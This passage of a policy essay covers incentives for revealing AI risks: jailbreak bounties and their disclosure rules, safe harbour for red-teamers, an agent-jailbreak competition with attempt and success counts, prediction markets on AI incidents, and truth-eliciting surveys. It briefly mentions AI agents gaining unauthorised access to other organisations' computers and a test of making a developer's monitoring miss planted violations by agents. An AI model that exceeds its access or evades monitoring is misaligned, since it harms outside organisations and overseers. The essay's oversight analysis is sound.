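Anthropic says in the rules of its security bounty that it supports researchers' right to publish and will never stop them from reporting a similar flaw to another company. But researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone about the original flaw, and the rules set no deadline for that confirmation. Anthropic's safeguard bounty is much stricter, as participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

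Secrecy is easier to justify for a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon than for most security flaws. But jailbreaks are likely to work on several companies' models, so the stricter rule stops participants from warning other developers when those developers may most need to know. Anthropic could solve this by letting participants report jailbreaks in confidence to other developers' safety teams.

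When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told the journalist Alexander Culafi that the bounty's non-disclosure rule was "shortsighted". She said that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements without guaranteed pay, and that the public should know about flaws a company chooses not to fix.

Some invented figures illustrate her point about pay. A researcher who needs 200 hours to look for a universal jailbreak and has a 2% chance of winning $35,000 can expect $700 on average, or $3.50 an hour. Many skilled people would do it anyway to build a reputation, but they lose much of that reward if an agreement lets them say they took part and forbids them to show what they found.

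A company could keep the dangerous details secret and still publish how many people took part in a bounty, how long they worked, how many succeeded and what they earned. If skilled people spent 10,000 hours trying to win $50,000 and all failed, customers would learn that the safeguard was hard to break. When the company publishes nothing, customers cannot tell a safeguard that nobody broke from one that several people did.

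### Why a count of flaws does not measure risk

A company that pays bounties for 60 flaws may have worse products than one that pays for 10, or it may have offered more money and attracted better researchers. The number of undiscovered flaws matters more, and reports that companies refuse to pay for can help estimate it.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of the next catch already have marks. The same method works for flaws. Suppose one group of researchers finds 40 flaws, and a second group working separately finds 30, of which 10 are duplicates. A third of the second group's flaws were already known, so the first group probably found about a third of all the flaws:

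**total flaws = (40 × 30) ÷ 10 = 120**

The two groups have found 60 different flaws between them, which leaves about 60 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the easy flaws. With 25 duplicates instead of 10, the estimate would have been 48 flaws in total, with only three left to find. Bounties usually pay nothing for duplicates, but a company that published how many it received would tell outsiders more than one that published only its payments.

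Even a good estimate of the number of flaws leaves out how much damage each could do. A hundred flaws that each expose one user's settings matter less than a single jailbreak that helps someone start an epidemic.

### Machine-written reports

AI has made it very easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist. In January 2026, curl, a free tool that many programs use to transfer data, ended its bounty after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI, according to Clubic. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the bounty had uncovered 87 real vulnerabilities since 2019 and paid more than $100,000. But the share of genuine reports had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025. If each report takes two hours to check, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from about 13 hours to 40.

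Ending curl's bounty removed the incentive to send worthless reports, but it also removed a reason for skilled people to spend time on the project. Companies with paid staff have tried other ways to deal with bad reports. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of every flaw and may reject AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. OpenAI pays a 15% bonus for a high-quality report, which rewards researchers for doing more of the checking themselves.

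A refundable deposit could work better than either. Suppose a machine-written report costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $500. The sender gains an average of $4 per report, so he will send as many as he can. If he must also deposit $10, which he loses when the report is worthless, he loses an average of $5.90 per report. An expert whose reports succeed 60% of the time would lose an average of $4 per report in deposits and earn an average of $300 in bounties. A deposit might still deter students and people in poor countries, so a company could waive it for anyone who has already reported a real flaw.

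Banning AI from bounties would be a mistake because AI also finds real flaws. According to a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated in November, the company uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in widely used free software, and pays outside security firms to check the results before anyone contacts the software's maintainers. The company that generates the reports therefore pays for the checking, whereas curl's volunteers had to check reports themselves.

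### Researchers whom nobody invited

Many researchers test AI models without joining a bounty, because no programme covers the problem that interests them or because they want to publish. They risk losing their accounts, since companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to make a model produce harmful material. Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen in the winter of 2023–24 while he was showing that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. A company might also sue, or claim that the researcher broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under that law, but testing a model for racial bias may not count as security research.

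Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. They would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, or at least to let them appeal suspensions. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, because a company that picks its own testers can leave out its critics.

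Companies have been more willing to promise not to take legal action against researchers than to protect their accounts. OpenAI's earlier bounty rules extended safe harbour to research on model behaviour even though it earned no bounty. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over security research that follows its policy, but it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise for AI research that companies can adopt, so that researchers don't have to interpret a different policy for each company. These promises do not bind prosecutors or other companies.

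Anthropic also gives participants in its safeguard bounty free access to a copy of its latest model, which they can attack with authorisation and without fear of losing their accounts. But Anthropic chooses the participants and requires them to sign its non-disclosure agreement, so a critic who wants to publish gets neither the access nor the protection.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) called for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many more kinds of flaw, and a central body to pass each report to every developer it might affect. Software security already has much of this. OpenAI, for example, lists its confirmed vulnerabilities by their numbers in an international catalogue and credits finders who want to be named. That catalogue is for security vulnerabilities, so it would not include a model's tendency to flatter its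 users. The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could become part of a shared system for jailbreaks, though companies would still control it.

### Bounties that companies do not control

A government or charity could instead fund a bounty and choose which dangers to include. In *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Patrick Levermore thought the most promising design was for an independent body to define dangerous capabilities and pay anyone who shows that a model has them. He estimated that a well-funded trial would cost up to $500,000 and take about four months of staff time. Ordinary bug bounties had attracted roughly one participant for every $50 in prizes, though the closest equivalent for AI had produced few useful examples.

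Levermore was not confident that bounties would remain a good idea as AI improves. An open contest teaches many people how to make a model dangerous, and one of them might misuse that knowledge or cause an accident. That worry has grown since 2023, and it is a strong reason to limit contests on biological weapons to people the organiser has vetted.

A 2025 competition closely resembled Levermore's proposal. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with the British government's AI Security Institute, and AI developers were among the sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people competed for about $170,000 by trying to make 22 AI agents break their rules. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, according to Zou and colleagues' *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

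The organisers counted failures as well as successes, so their results are a better guide to risk than a list of payments would be. Only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. In fact, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

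An independent organiser still needs the developer's cooperation to test a model that is available only through the developer's servers. The developer can suspend participants' accounts or quietly change the model before the judges have confirmed a result. A company that sponsors the bounty can also bring back the conflict of interest by threatening to withdraw its money if it dislikes the scope. The organiser should therefore collect the prize money in advance, publish the rules before testing begins, and get the developer's written promise not to suspend accounts or change the model until the judges have finished.

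Organisers could also pay for a broader kind of flaw. In August 2024, 495 hackers took part in a bounty on OLMo, a model that anyone can download from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) reports that participants earned money by showing that the model's documentation needed correcting. They could win by showing that a problem was more common than the documentation suggested, even if they found no bug that engineers could fix. A similar bounty on system cards would pay outsiders to show that a frontier developer's claims about its model are wrong. It would work best for precise claims, so developers might make vaguer ones unless the judges also paid for proof of a serious danger that the system card omitted.

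## Can prediction markets draw out what insiders know?

A bounty pays for a flaw someone can demonstrate, but an insider may have only a well-founded worry. A prediction market, where people bet on future events, could pay her if she proves right. Several large companies have run such markets on their own deadlines and sales, and the forecasts were good. Markets on AI dangers would be harder to run, partly because American law discourages the best-informed employees from trading on what they know.

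### How a prediction market works

The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the event is "this AI company will report a serious incident this year" and the contract costs 10 cents. An employee who thinks the chance is 60% expects to get back 60 cents for every 10 she spends, so she buys. Her buying pushes up the price, which stops rising when nobody thinks the contract is still a bargain. People therefore treat the price as a rough estimate of the event's probability.

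These estimates are often good. Collins, in *Prediction markets*, cites a study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, which take bets on American presidential elections. The study found that the markets' prices were more accurate than professional polls 74% of the time. But elections attract many traders and their results are public, whereas only a dozen people might know anything useful about one company's safety tests.

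A prediction market has two advantages over the rewards for whistleblowers and bug hunters. Traders can profit from their judgments as well as from documented facts, because they don't have to prove anything when they bet. They can also profit from knowing that a danger is smaller than others think, so the market doesn't favour alarming claims.

### Paying for honest probabilities

If a company asks a safety researcher for a probability and pays her according to what happens, an obvious payment formula can reward exaggeration. Suppose it pays her $1,000 multiplied by the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes an incident is 60% likely and says so, she can expect to earn 0.6 × $600 + 0.4 × $400 = $520. If she says 100%, she can expect 0.6 × $1,000 = $600.

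Under a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic rule, she does best by stating the probability she believes:

**payment = $5,000 + $1,000 × ln(probability she gave to the actual outcome)**

The natural logarithm (ln) of a number below 1 is negative, and it becomes more negative as the number gets smaller. So the lower the probability she gave the actual outcome, the more of the $5,000 she loses. The table shows what a researcher who believes the probability is 60% can expect.

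| She reports | Payment if there is an incident | Payment if there is none | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,697 | $4,895 | $3,576 |
| 60% | $4,489 | $4,084 | $4,327 |
| 90% | $4,895 | $2,697 | $4,016 |

If she reports r, the part of her expected payment that depends on r is proportional to 0.6 ln r + 0.4 ln(1 − r). Its slope is 0.6/r − 0.4/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = 0.6. The same algebra works for any other belief.

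Under the rule, a researcher who gave 0% to something that then happened would owe an infinite amount, so a company would have to limit the answers it accepts. If it accepted only answers between 1% and 99%, the lowest payment would be $395.

### Hanson's market maker

A scoring rule gets an estimate from one person. A market can combine what many people know, but each buyer needs a seller, and few people may want to bet on an obscure safety question. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson described a way to combine the two, called a "market scoring rule". It works as a scoring rule when there are few traders and, when there are many, as an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade.

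Each trader in effect replaces the previous forecast with her own and receives the difference between the two forecasts' scores. The sponsor therefore pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last. Hanson (2007) notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a group of traders costs the sponsor no more than a single trader.

The program sets its prices with a cost function:

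**C(q) = b ln(sum of exp(q_i/b))**

Here q_i is the number of shares the program has sold on outcome i, and each share pays $1 if that outcome happens. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of outcome i is exp(q_i/b) divided by the sum of exp(q_j/b) over all outcomes j.

Suppose b is $1,000 and the opening price of "the company will report a serious incident this year" is 10%. The sponsor can set this price by starting the program as if it had already sold 2,197 "no" shares and no "yes" shares. The "no" term is then exp(2.197) = 9 and the "yes" term is 1, so the price of "yes" is 1 ÷ 10. The cost function is $1,000 × ln(10) = $2,303.

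An insider who believes 60% buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 60%. She needs 2,603 shares, which raise the "yes" term to 13.5 and the cost function to $1,000 × ln(22.5) = $3,114. She therefore pays $3,114 − $2,303 = $811. If the company reports an incident, her shares pay $2,603 and she gains $1,792. If it doesn't, she loses her $811. Her expected gain is

**0.6 × $1,792 − 0.4 × $811 = $751**

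This is also the difference between the expected payments for reporting 60% and 10% in the table above. An insider who disagreed only slightly with the price would earn very little. If she believed 15% instead of 60%, her expected gain would be $12.

A gain of $751 would cover almost none of the $1.2 million that the engineer in the earlier whistleblower example expects to lose by speaking out. To offset that loss, b would have to be $1.2 million ÷ 0.751, or about $1.6 million. The sponsor could then lose up to 2.303 × $1.6 million, or about $3.7 million, on a single question. Unlike a whistleblower reward, the market would also require the engineer to stake about $1.3 million of her own money, with a 40% chance of losing it.

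A smaller market might be enough if she could trade without her employer finding out, since she would then risk less. She would also have a reason to trade quickly, because if ten engineers have seen the same test result, the first to trade can take most of the profit.

### Markets inside Google, Ford and Koch Industries

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the largest study of prediction markets inside companies, covers Google, Ford and an anonymous third company. In their 2013 working paper, Cowgill and Zitzewitz identify the third company as Koch Industries, a producer of fuel, chemicals and other basic materials. They also explain there that interest in such markets came partly from the hope that they would reveal information that staff withhold for fear of punishment.

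The researchers compared the markets with experts by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecasts and results.

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2005–07 | 2010 | 2008–13 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | company goals, such as deadlines and user numbers | weekly car sales; new features | economic and political events |
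| Reward | $10,000 in raffle prizes each quarter | several $100 gift certificates | public recognition |
| Market's error compared with experts' | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

The markets did better in every comparison, even though the prizes were tiny. Ford's result is the most impressive, because Ford employs professional forecasters and plans its production around their work. But with only 78 forecasts, a difference that large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. The experts at Google and Koch had only helped to divide the possible results into ranges, and may have put less effort into that than into a formal forecast.

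Google's results matter most for AI risk because its traders were betting on their own company's failures. At first they were too optimistic, especially about deadlines. After adjustment for other biases, prices overstated the chance of finishing a project on time by about 24 percentage points. Traders also became more optimistic the day after Google's share price rose. The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period, as unsuccessful traders left and experienced ones bet against it.

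The people working on a project did not correct the price. They and their friends made 10% of the trades, leaned towards optimism, and did not consistently make money. They may have wanted to impress managers, or believed in their own work. Long-serving programmers at Google's headquarters were less optimistic and traded more profitably. A safety market might likewise get its best forecasts from engineers who know how the company works but did not build the model in question, provided the company let them see enough of the model to judge it.

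One episode at Google shows how a market price can lead managers to act. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new team, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. An executive drew laughter at a company meeting by saying he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Managers looked into the problem, changed their plans and made the hire that quarter.

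### Betting on whether studies replicate

Scientists have used markets to find out which published results their colleagues privately doubt. In *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research* (2015), Anna Dreber, Thomas Pfeiffer and colleagues gave researchers $100 each to bet on whether psychology experiments would produce the same result when other teams repeated them. Counting a final price above 50% as a prediction of success, the market was right about 29 of the 41 completed experiments (71%). A survey of the traders beforehand was right 58% of the time. Traders were still too optimistic, with an average price of 55% when only 39% of the results held up.

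Later markets did about as well. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and the market correctly predicted 18 of the results. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled 103 findings from four such projects. The markets were right 73% of the time, but their prices correlated with the results only slightly better than the average survey answers did (0.58 against 0.56).

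Much of the benefit may therefore have come from asking the researchers, with or without bets. That is encouraging for a company that can't run a market, though the researchers risked nothing by answering a confidential survey about other people's experiments. Employees who doubt their own company's safety claims risk more by answering honestly, and nobody has run a comparable test on them.

Replication markets also worked because somebody had already committed to repeating the experiments. AI companies could copy this by listing 50 possible safety tests, letting staff bet on the result of each, and having outsiders run five chosen at random. The prices would suggest which of the other 45 to run next.

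### Why companies drop their markets

The economist Alex Tabarrok summarised Cowgill and Zitzewitz's findings in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). According to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), Hanson replied that it depends on what one means by "worked", because the companies had discontinued their markets. Google staff started a second market years later, but Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a mixed record there and at many other companies.

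Hanson argues that managers often do not want the answers that prediction markets provide. A manager whose project misses its deadline would like to say that nobody could have known, but she can't if the market price had put the chance of meeting it at 20% for months. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which they could not name, became a famous failure.

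They also suggest less damning reasons. Managers may have already known about the problem, so that the market mainly discouraged the staff. Optimism can help a company if it makes people work harder. A listed company also has a legal problem, because a prediction market price that reveals an imminent failure may be inside information. The company would then have to stop its staff from trading its shares or tell investors early. Google decided against markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions.

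Company prediction markets may also close for more mundane reasons. Somebody has to write the questions and keep colleagues interested, and the market may end when that person changes jobs. Managers have no reason to pay for forecasts they don't use.

If Hanson's explanation is right, managers will tolerate markets about the outside world and close those about their own projects. Koch's markets covered only outside events and were still running after nearly five years, which fits his explanation but fits the legal one equally well. The accounts of the four closures are anecdotes from interviews, and nobody knows how many markets forecast bad news and stayed open.

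An AI company would also have a legal reason to avoid a market on its own safety. If the market price implied a 60% chance of a serious incident and the company launched anyway, victims' lawyers could use the price as evidence that it knew of the danger. Managers who fear this may prefer not to run a market, just as they may prefer not to run a test. A regulator could weaken that motive by requiring large developers to collect staff forecasts, though it would be hard to make anyone take the exercise seriously.

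### The dispute over insider trading

Outsiders could instead run a public market and hope that employees trade on it. Hanson has long defended such trading, arguing that prediction markets exist to collect information and insiders have the most, so excluding them makes prices less accurate. An employee who buys "yes" after seeing an alarming test also warns the public without revealing the test.

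Opponents object that an insider who trades on information her employer gave her in confidence is breaking a promise to enrich herself. She may also keep quiet about a flaw until she has traded, because the price moves against her if colleagues find out first. Her silence could delay the repair by days.

Other traders lose what an insider gains, which seems unfair to them and may drive them away. Suppose a "yes" share pays $1 if an incident happens. The chance of an incident is 10% as far as the public knows, but insiders buy only when they know it is 60%. If a fifth of buyers are insiders, the shares sold will pay an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 cents, so sellers must charge at least that much to avoid losing money. Ordinary buyers won't pay 20 cents for something they think is worth 10, so they leave. Sellers then face only insiders and must charge 60 cents. Insiders gain nothing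 by buying at that price, so trading stops and the price reveals nothing about what they know.

Hanson's market maker largely solves this problem, because the sponsor has agreed in advance to lose money to better-informed traders, but it doesn't address the insider's broken promise to the employer. The case for letting insiders trade is strongest when the employer has consented or when the public badly needs the information. When the public does need it, though, people would usually learn more from a report to a regulator than from a market price.

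### AI employees and public markets in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, including Polymarket. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, the data firm Unusual Whales had found 60 accounts with 77 suspicious positions on events connected with OpenAI. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. In another, a new account made more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return after the board fired him in 2023. These patterns are suspicious, but a lucky guess or a rumour could produce some of them.

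In May, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lives in Switzerland. They allege that he used an internal tool to see confidential search data, then bet on Google's annual list of top searches before its release. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts his stakes at about $2.75 million and his profit at about $1.2 million. He faces up to 10 years in prison for commodities fraud and up to 20 each for wire fraud and money laundering. In September he asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he traded outside the United States. The government replies that Google is an American company and that some of the people he bet against were in the United States. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes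 the case as the first prediction-market insider trading charge against an employee of a public company.

None of these bets is known to have concerned a safety problem. The suspicious trades on OpenAI were about product launches and Altman's job, which are popular subjects for bets that can be settled quickly. The trades show that people will use inside information when a market pays for it, but not that the public would learn much about danger as a result.

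Some companies have responded by forbidding the bets. OpenAI updated its policy to ban them explicitly shortly before the dismissal, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Semafor asked more than 100 businesses, including banks and law firms, about their rules in March, and few had any that mentioned prediction markets. Apple restricted betting by its employees and contractors in November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

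### What American law forbids

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, treats most prediction market contracts as swaps, a kind of derivative. Its Rule 180.1 forbids fraud in connection with swaps, including trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, such as an employer. By October 2026 the CFTC had brought four cases over prediction markets, according to National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*. The first, in April, was against a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, who allegedly made about $400,000 by betting on a secret American operation in Venezuela.

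A safety researcher who bet on an incident after seeing her company's confidential tests would therefore risk prosecution as well as dismissal. The whistleblower laws that protect reports to officials have no provisions on betting. She couldn't count on secrecy either. Polymarket accounts don't carry their owners' names, but anyone can trace their trades. Mondaq's *Do Your Insider Trading Policies Cover The Prediction Markets?* adds that Kalshi, a large American exchange, bans trading on inside information and can close an offender's account or keep the offender's money.

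The reach of the CFTC's authority is uncertain because a contract counts as a swap only if the event has a potential economic consequence. The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) reports that on 10 November a federal judge in New York ruled that one platform's sports contracts were not swaps and that the state could apply its gambling laws to them. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) reports that another judge refused to dismiss the charges against Van Dyke but left for trial whether the contracts were swaps. This uncertainty offers a researcher little protection. A serious incident at a large AI company would probably cost it and its customers a lot of money, so a contract on one would probably count as a swap, and prosecutors can charge wire fraud even if it does not.

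The rule applies only when someone breaches a duty, so an employer could probably avoid the problem by giving staff permission to trade. This suggests a market that the company authorises and an outside sponsor funds. The company would also have to agree to publish the prices, or only its managers would learn from them.

### What a price on AI risk can miss

The company often determines how a question about AI risk resolves. Suppose insiders think there is a 60% chance of a serious incident this year, but only a 25% chance that the company would report it if it happened. The right price for "the company will report a serious incident" is then 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%. Outsiders would see the same price if the chance of an incident were 15% and the company reported everything. Employees who had bet on "no" would also have a reason to want an incident kept quiet.

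A market can't price the worst outcomes. If an AI catastrophe kills everyone or destroys the financial system, nobody will collect on a "yes" share, so a trader who cares only about money will pay nothing for one, however likely she thinks the catastrophe is. Two people can avoid this problem by having the sceptic pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still here in 2030. The sceptic in such a bet has to trust the other person for years, and a worried person can get the same deal from an ordinary loan.

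Small markets are also cheap to manipulate. With b at $1,000, a company could push the price from 60% back to 10% by staking $1,792. With b at $1.6 million, it would have to stake almost $2.9 million. In large public markets, other traders have usually noticed attempts at manipulation and bet against them. Hanson argues that manipulators improve accuracy by giving informed people more money to win. Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that this depends on other traders being able to enter the market and inform themselves. In a market on one company's safety, the only people who could correct the price may be a few employees who are afraid to trade.

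A large market tempts people to cause the event they bet on. The insider who moved the price from 10% to 60% with b at $1.6 million would collect about $4.2 million if the company reported an incident. An engineer in her position might leave a flaw unrepaired, and someone less scrupulous might exploit it. The CFTC charged the former congressman George Santos with manipulation for allegedly misleading people about whether he would attend the State of the Union address while trading on that question. He settled. Mondaq's *CFTC Regulatory Developments On Prediction Markets And Event Contracts* explains that American exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The CFTC can also prohibit contracts that involve war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest, and in June it proposed clearer criteria for doing so, according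 to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?*. Limiting each person's stake would reduce the temptation, but also the reward for honest insiders.

A market price shows how worried traders are, but not why. If it jumps from 10% to 60%, managers know that somebody has learned something, but not which model or safeguard to examine. They could narrow down the cause by opening separate markets on cyberattacks, weapons and monitoring failures. Asking staff directly would be quicker if they felt safe enough to answer.

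### Conditional markets

The most useful forecasts for a company would compare its options. In a conditional market, traders bet on what will happen if the company makes a certain decision, and get their money back if it doesn't. In one market, they might bet on whether a serious incident will follow an October model launch, and in another, on whether one will follow a delay. Choosing whichever option has the lower price can be a bad mistake, because the company may have reasons for its decision that also affect the risk.

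Suppose half of new models have a hidden flaw. A flawed model has a 40% chance of causing an incident if the company launches on time and 20% if it delays for repairs. For a sound model the chances are 4% and 2%, so delay halves the risk in both cases. The company's private tests are fairly good, and it launches 90% of sound models on time but only 10% of flawed ones. Nine in ten of the models it launches on time are therefore sound, while nine in ten of those it delays are flawed. Traders who understand this will set these prices:

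- incident if the company launches on time: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%
- incident if the company delays: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%

Delay appears to more than double the risk. Both prices are accurate forecasts, but they reflect which models the company delays as well as how delay affects the risk.

The problem would disappear if the company sometimes decided by lottery whether to launch, and only bets on those decisions counted. But few companies would launch a dangerous model because of a lottery. Traders would also have little reason to take part, because if the lottery settled one decision in 20, an expected gain of $751 would shrink to $38.

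Ford avoided the problem by having staff bet on test results instead of decisions. They predicted which new car features focus groups would like, and Ford showed every feature to a focus group whatever its market price. Ford later said the trading helped persuade it not to offer a built-in vacuum cleaner or a Ford-branded bicycle carrier. These feature markets were the least accurate in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study, because traders greatly overestimated features that had only lukewarm support among staff.

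### Two questions that would work and one that would not

A company could follow Ford's example and ask about a test that outsiders will run in any case:

*"During March 2027, will the named evaluator, with the access of an ordinary engineer, find a way to make this developer's monitoring system miss at least 100 of 1,000 planted violations by its internal agents? The evaluator will run the test whatever the price and publish the answer by 15 April."*

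An employee who suspects a weakness like the one METR found at Anthropic could profit by betting on this question, and the company couldn't change the answer by staying silent. The evaluator and its staff would have to refrain from betting.

A question about real incidents needs a source of evidence other than the developer:

*"By 31 December 2027, will a victim, a court or a government agency publicly confirm that this developer's AI agents gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computers during 2027? Three judges with no stake in the developer or the market will decide by 31 January 2028. If nobody has confirmed an intrusion, the answer is no."*

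Hugging Face's announcement would have settled a question like this once someone established whose agents were responsible. The market price would still understate the danger, because victims may not notice an intrusion, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

The question that many people most want to ask would not work:

*"Is this developer's next model a danger to humanity?"*

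The question "Is this model dangerous?" has no date by which it must be settled and no test that would settle it, and traders would disagree about what "dangerous" means. If the model did no harm in its first year, people who had bet on "yes" could still say that it was dangerous and everyone had been lucky. If it killed everyone, they could not collect their winnings. Any payment for honest answers to a question that never resolves has to depend on something other than the outcome.

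## How can people report what cannot be checked, or report without being identified?

A bet cannot reward an honest answer to "Is this developer's next model a danger to humanity?", because no outcome will settle the question. For such questions, economists have designed payments that depend on how a person's answer compares with other people's. These payments do little for an employee who would tell the truth if her employer could not trace it to her. She needs a way to report anonymously, which requires different methods.

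### Paying people according to what colleagues say

A company could ask two researchers the same question and pay them if they agree, but this would discourage unusual warnings. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Each researcher sees a warning sign 80% of the time if the model is flawed and 20% of the time if it is sound. For a researcher who has seen a sign, the chance of a flaw rises to 30.8%, and the chance that her colleague has seen one too is

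**0.308 × 80% + 0.692 × 20% = 38%**

Her colleague has probably seen nothing, so she is more likely to be paid if she says that she has seen nothing either.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a better method called peer prediction. The company treats the researcher's report as a forecast of what her colleague will report. If she reports a warning sign, the company enters a 38% forecast that her colleague will too. If she reports nothing, it enters 22%, which is the right figure for someone who has seen nothing. It then pays her for that forecast by a proper scoring rule. A researcher who has seen a sign expects to be paid most for the 38% forecast, because it matches her real belief, and she can get it entered only by reporting the sign.

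Under the logarithmic rule from the previous section, she can expect $4,334 for reporting the sign and $4,261 for hiding it. An extra $73 won't persuade someone who thinks the warning will hurt her career. If she values that damage at $10,000, the company would have to raise the rule's $1,000 multiplier to about $138,000 to offset it.

Honesty is a Nash equilibrium here, meaning nobody gains by lying as long as the others are honest. But there are other equilibria. If both researchers always say they have seen nothing, each receives $4,756, which is more than an honest researcher can expect to receive, whatever she has seen. A safety team whose members talk every day could easily settle on that answer, especially if they own shares in the company.

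In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Xi Alice Gao and colleagues had volunteers play a repeated online game with peer prediction payments. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, whereas most players who were not paid this way told the truth. Peer prediction may therefore do harm where people otherwise have no strong reason to lie.

The company also has to know the 10%, 80% and 20% in the example before it can calculate anything. It might have such figures for a routine test, but nobody has them for the chance that a future model escapes human control.

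### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, describes a method that doesn't need those figures. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. A formula then rewards "surprisingly common" answers, which are those given more often than people predicted.

Suppose a company asks 200 employees whether its next model is too dangerous to release. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share.

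| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 15% | ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 0.69 |
| No | 70% | 84% | ln(0.70 ÷ 0.84) = −0.18 |

The predictions do not add up to 100% because Prelec uses geometric averages. Each employee gets a second score for the accuracy of her prediction. It is zero if she predicts the shares perfectly and negative otherwise.

The worried employees score better despite being a minority. They have a reason to answer honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. The worried employees predict on average that 25% will say "yes", and the others predict 12%. Employees in both groups therefore expect their own answer to be more common than their colleagues predict. Prelec proved that if everyone else is truthful, honesty gives the highest expected score even to people who believe few others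 agree with them.

His proof is for very large groups, although later researchers designed a version of the method for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people. The proof also assumes that people form their opinions independently and that they all know how likely each opinion is to arise, as Sharad Goel and colleagues explain in *Collective Revelation*. Employees of AI companies read the same test results and argue about them in the same group chats, so their opinions are far from independent.

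Respondents could also collude without lowering their average scores. If everyone says "no" and predicts that everyone will, each person scores zero. When the two scores count equally, honest people also score zero on average, because some people's gains are offset by others' losses. An employee who wants the launch to go ahead because she owns shares would then lose nothing by joining in.

Experiments have been more encouraging. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people which brands and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the names were invented. People whose pay depended on their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names, even when the researchers also gave them a reason to exaggerate.

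Scientists' admissions of their own misconduct are closer to unwelcome safety information. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 academic psychologists. They told some participants that truthful answers, as scored by the truth serum, would increase a donation to a charity of their choice. In this group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, and 23% admitted stopping data collection early because they already had the result they wanted, compared with 16%. Few of the psychologists probably worked through the formula, so being told that lying would reduce the donation may have mattered more than the mathematics.

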